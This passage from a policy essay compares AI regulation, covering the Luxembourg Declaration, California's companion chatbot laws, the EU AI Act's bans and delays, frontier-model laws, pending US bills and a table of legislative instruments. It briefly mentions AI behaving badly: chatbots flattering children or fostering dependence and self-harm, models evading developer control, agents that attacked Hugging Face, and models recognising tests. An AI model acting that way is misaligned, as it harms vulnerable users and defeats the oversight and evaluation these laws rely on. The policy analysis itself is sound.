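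The general assembly of Humanists International adopted the Luxembourg Declaration on 6 July 2025, at a meeting that no safety organisation convened. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) says the association drafted the declaration with input from AI experts and other member organisations. Its ten principles cover human judgement, the common good, democratic governance, transparency, protection from harm, shared prosperity, artists, truth, future generations, and human flourishing.

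The declaration from Humanists International, a secular group, includes much that the Pro-Human coalition left out. It names racism, sexism, homophobia and ableism, calls for investment in training and social protection, and covers other animals and the environment. It supports long-term safety research, and so accepts that catastrophic risk exists, but it proposes no specific prohibitions in response. It has no ban on superintelligence, and it does not call for an off-switch or criminal penalties for executives.

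The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk has a general objection to documents of this kind. *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press five months before the Pro-Human declaration, responds to Torres's essay on people who would welcome humanity's replacement. Blaszczyk shares Torres's worry but thinks humanist language is just as easy to misuse. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI made "human flourishing" a goal of a deregulation programme. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission used the phrase seventeen times in one conversation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes most restrictions on technology, wrote a manifesto about "becoming fully human".

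In Blaszczyk's best example, courts and copyright offices declare that human authors are at the centre of copyright law, which he calls "nominal legal humanism". But the law may still protect works made with AI, and the money usually goes to publishers and other intermediaries. A novelist could win the argument about what copyright is for and still earn no more. He also mentions rules that require a person to oversee an AI system, since that person may approve decisions they cannot evaluate.

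This shows that the word "flourishing" doesn't by itself determine what a principle requires. The same is true of "safety", which companies have used both to request regulation and to justify secrecy. Blaszczyk doesn't claim that every humanist rule is empty, and he points out that lobbyists would not work so hard to destroy insignificant laws. His argument gives us a reason to ask what a principle would forbid, whatever words it uses.

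On a generous reading, an inspector visiting a company could check compliance with perhaps fifteen of the 33 Pro-Human principles without first working out what a good life is. She could check whether the company labels AI-generated content, whether it tested a chatbot for its effect on suicidal users, and whether an off-switch works. She could do little with the principle that AI development should create "authentic value", because companies believe their own products already do.

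The Luxembourg principles do worse, because even the firmest, which keeps decisions that deeply affect people's lives in human hands, would allow a benefits officer to approve everything in two seconds. The Pro-Human ban on systems that "autonomously self-improve" has the same gap. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a company could comply by keeping one engineer to approve each change. Humanist critics and safety researchers therefore both need a way to measure whether the person in charge is really deciding.

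### Companion chatbots

California has turned several of these principles into law, in two steps. The first is *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in force since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it isn't one. Operators also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

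The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Slot machines keep people playing in much the same way. The enacted law has no such rule, so a company could comply with it and still design its chatbot to be as hard to stop using as possible.

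Washington and Oregon went further in March, passing laws that cover chatbot design and methods of keeping users engaged (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws by mid-year.

California's second statute, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

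*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) is the best answer so far to the charge of emptiness. From July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and using "excessive praise or flattery". By default, a chatbot may not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults.

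Most of these rules restate something in the Pro-Human declaration, which opposes "sycophantic validation" and emotional leverage over children. Legislators decided what the words would mean in practice, but some of the terms will be hard to apply. A court will have to judge when praise is "disproportionate to the context", and expert reviewers of ImpactBench conversations often disagreed about whether a behaviour had occurred.

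The evidence for the rules is uneven. Controlled experiments support the ban on flattery, though they mostly involved adults. The time limits have less support because the trials didn't randomly assign people to use chatbots for different lengths of time. Legislators can reasonably be more cautious with children than the evidence requires, especially when parents can relax a limit that doesn't suit their child. The rule on emotional support carries a risk, because a teenager with no trusted adult may need somewhere to start looking for help. The law leaves room for this by allowing chatbots to provide information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

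If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it can either notify a linked parent, as long as that would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. (Lecher reports that operators must alert parents, which is stricter than the statute.) Dignity can support both a parent's wish to know and a child's wish for privacy, so the principle alone could not have produced this rule.

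Protecting children also conflicts with privacy when users sign up. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. For app users, the age will usually come from the phone's operating system. For browser users, California's proposed rules would accept facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether the user is a minor. The Pro-Human declaration asks for child protection, liberty and privacy without ranking them, but Californian legislators had to decide how much information about adults companies could collect to protect children.

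### Europe's bans and delays

The European Union's AI Act combines the humanist and extinction-focused framings. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices, including social scoring, AI that exploits people's age or disability to cause significant harm, and most software that infers workers' or pupils' emotions. These bans come from concern for dignity, and an inspector can check whether a company has broken them. For example, a company that sells software to detect bored employees breaks the law whether or not the software works. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them.

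A third part of the Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. It would require oversight by a person who understands the system's limits, can override it and stays aware of the temptation to trust it too much. Employers would have to inform workers before using such a system on them. These duties, which have not yet taken effect, are the ones that would matter most to a family that loses its benefits.

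The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main start date for the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

The official explanation for postponing the rules on hiring software was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that businesses had complained about the burden. Neither reason involves extinction, although the timing could suggest that extinction risk took priority over everyday harm, because the duties on the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The delay also fits Blaszczyk's argument, since Europe kept its humanist principles while postponing the rules that would have cost companies most.

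### Frontier-model laws and the bills in Congress

California's law on the most advanced models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, must report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

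California's legislators avoided the argument about the probability of extinction by setting a much lower threshold for harm. Under their law, a risk is "catastrophic" if a model could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These incidents include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Legislators who think extinction is impossible could still vote for this law, and many presumably did.

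The law on catastrophic risk is also limited to harm from a "single incident", so it would not count sixty suicides in sixty different towns if a flattering chatbot contributed to them. Companion chatbot laws might cover those deaths one by one. Neither kind of law covers harms that have no identifiable victim, such as a ministry slowly losing the ability to judge for itself. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and Kulveit's gradual disempowerment are the theories that join the two framings most closely, but they have so far had very little effect on legislation.

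Richards and colleagues argued that the framings compete because a legislature can pass only so many laws a year. California, at least, has passed laws reflecting both. Newsom signed the frontier AI law on 29 September 2025 and the first companion chatbot law fourteen days later. That October he also vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. This humanist demand failed because of its effect on employers, not because legislators passed a bill about extinction instead. One state's record cannot settle the matter, however, and legislatures with shorter sessions may have time for fewer laws.

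In December 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

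The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most ambitious. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could give workers and schools time to adjust, as humanist critics want, but a regulator who considered only the danger of losing control of AI would have no reason to use it for that. Most of the measures would not take effect for eighteen months.

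### Five instruments

The table compares five things a legislature can do. It assumes that somebody enforces each one.

| Instrument | Example | Everyday harm it reduces | Catastrophic risk it reduces | Where it serves only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Adam's Law; MONITOR Act | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or dependence | Models that escape control or help to make weapons | When the tests look for only one kind of harm |
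| Liability | SB 243; SAFE AI Act draft | Injuries to users who can sue | Careless experiments that damage other people's systems | Everyday harm, once the damage exceeds what the company can pay |
| Limits on companion design | Adam's Law | Flattery, dependence and compulsive use | Very little, except perhaps mass manipulation | Everyday harm, almost entirely |
| Worker consultation | German works councils | Intrusive monitoring and sudden layoffs | Gradual disempowerment | Everyday harm, if the danger is a sudden escape |
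| Pause on superintelligence | Pro-Human declaration; no law yet | Future mass displacement of workers | Loss of control over a superintelligence | Catastrophic risk, as far as existing products are concerned |

Both sides could gain the most from testing, but mainly by sharing methods, such as ways to keep a model from recognising a test. The tests themselves are different. Under Adam's Law, a company may reuse a risk assessment done for another law only if the scope and effect are substantially similar. A parent would learn nothing about flattery from an assessment of whether a model could escape, so the company would need to assess both.

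Liability works well for a chatbot that injures one person and badly for a disaster. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion is considering an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion,

but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected cost is only

100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $100 million.

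It therefore has a hundredth of the incentive to be careful that it should. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, and the Pro-Human declaration proposes criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. But a law meant to prevent the largest harms has to let somebody stop the experiment in advance.

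Worker consultation is more useful for preventing catastrophe than it looks. In Germany, employee-elected works councils have a legal say over technology that monitors workers' performance. This slows some changes managers want and preserves a little of the influence people lose as machines replace them. The same right could matter inside an AI company, where employees are often the first to learn that a model has misbehaved. California's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers is a labour right that directly serves safety, and the unions and the Future of Life Institute could naturally have demanded it together.

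The two columns differ most on companion design and the pause. A legislature could adopt every rule in Adam's Law and be no better prepared for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Banning superintelligence would not help the insurance clerk, the lonely teenager or the benefits claimant now, since the systems that affect them already exist. A ban would prevent some later displacement, but it would also delay any cures a superintelligence might find. If one country acted alone and developers elsewhere carried on, it might delay those cures without becoming safer.

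### After a law passes

A signed law shows that a proposal had enough support and that legislators could make it specific, but it doesn't show whether anyone is better off. Most of Adam's Law will not apply until July 2027, so it has not yet changed what chatbots are required to do for children.

Children may also get around the daily limit. It covers only one operator's chatbots, so a fourteen-year-old with accounts at three companies could still spend six hours a day talking to chatbots. Another might use an older brother's account. OpenAI's support for the law could mean it already planned to do much of what the law requires, in which case some improvement would have happened anyway.

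From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. These figures will be difficult to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has got better at detecting it. Independent auditors will check compliance with Adam's Law, and the attorney general is due to publish an annual report on the audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company had a protocol and followed it, but not whether the protocol helped.

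Researchers could compare teenagers in states that passed such laws early with teenagers in states that passed them later or not at all, much as Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces. The comparison would underestimate the laws' effect if companies changed their chatbots everywhere to avoid maintaining a separate version for each state, because teenagers in the other states would get the protections too.

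Laws on catastrophic risk are even harder to evaluate. If no model causes fifty deaths in the next five years, California's reporting rules may have prevented such a disaster, or there may have been none to prevent. Inspectors can check more immediate evidence, such as whether companies report incidents promptly, fix the problems they find, and ever delay a release because of a test. If a whistleblower exposed an incident that a company had concealed, that would also be some evidence that the law helped, since she might have kept quiet without its protection.
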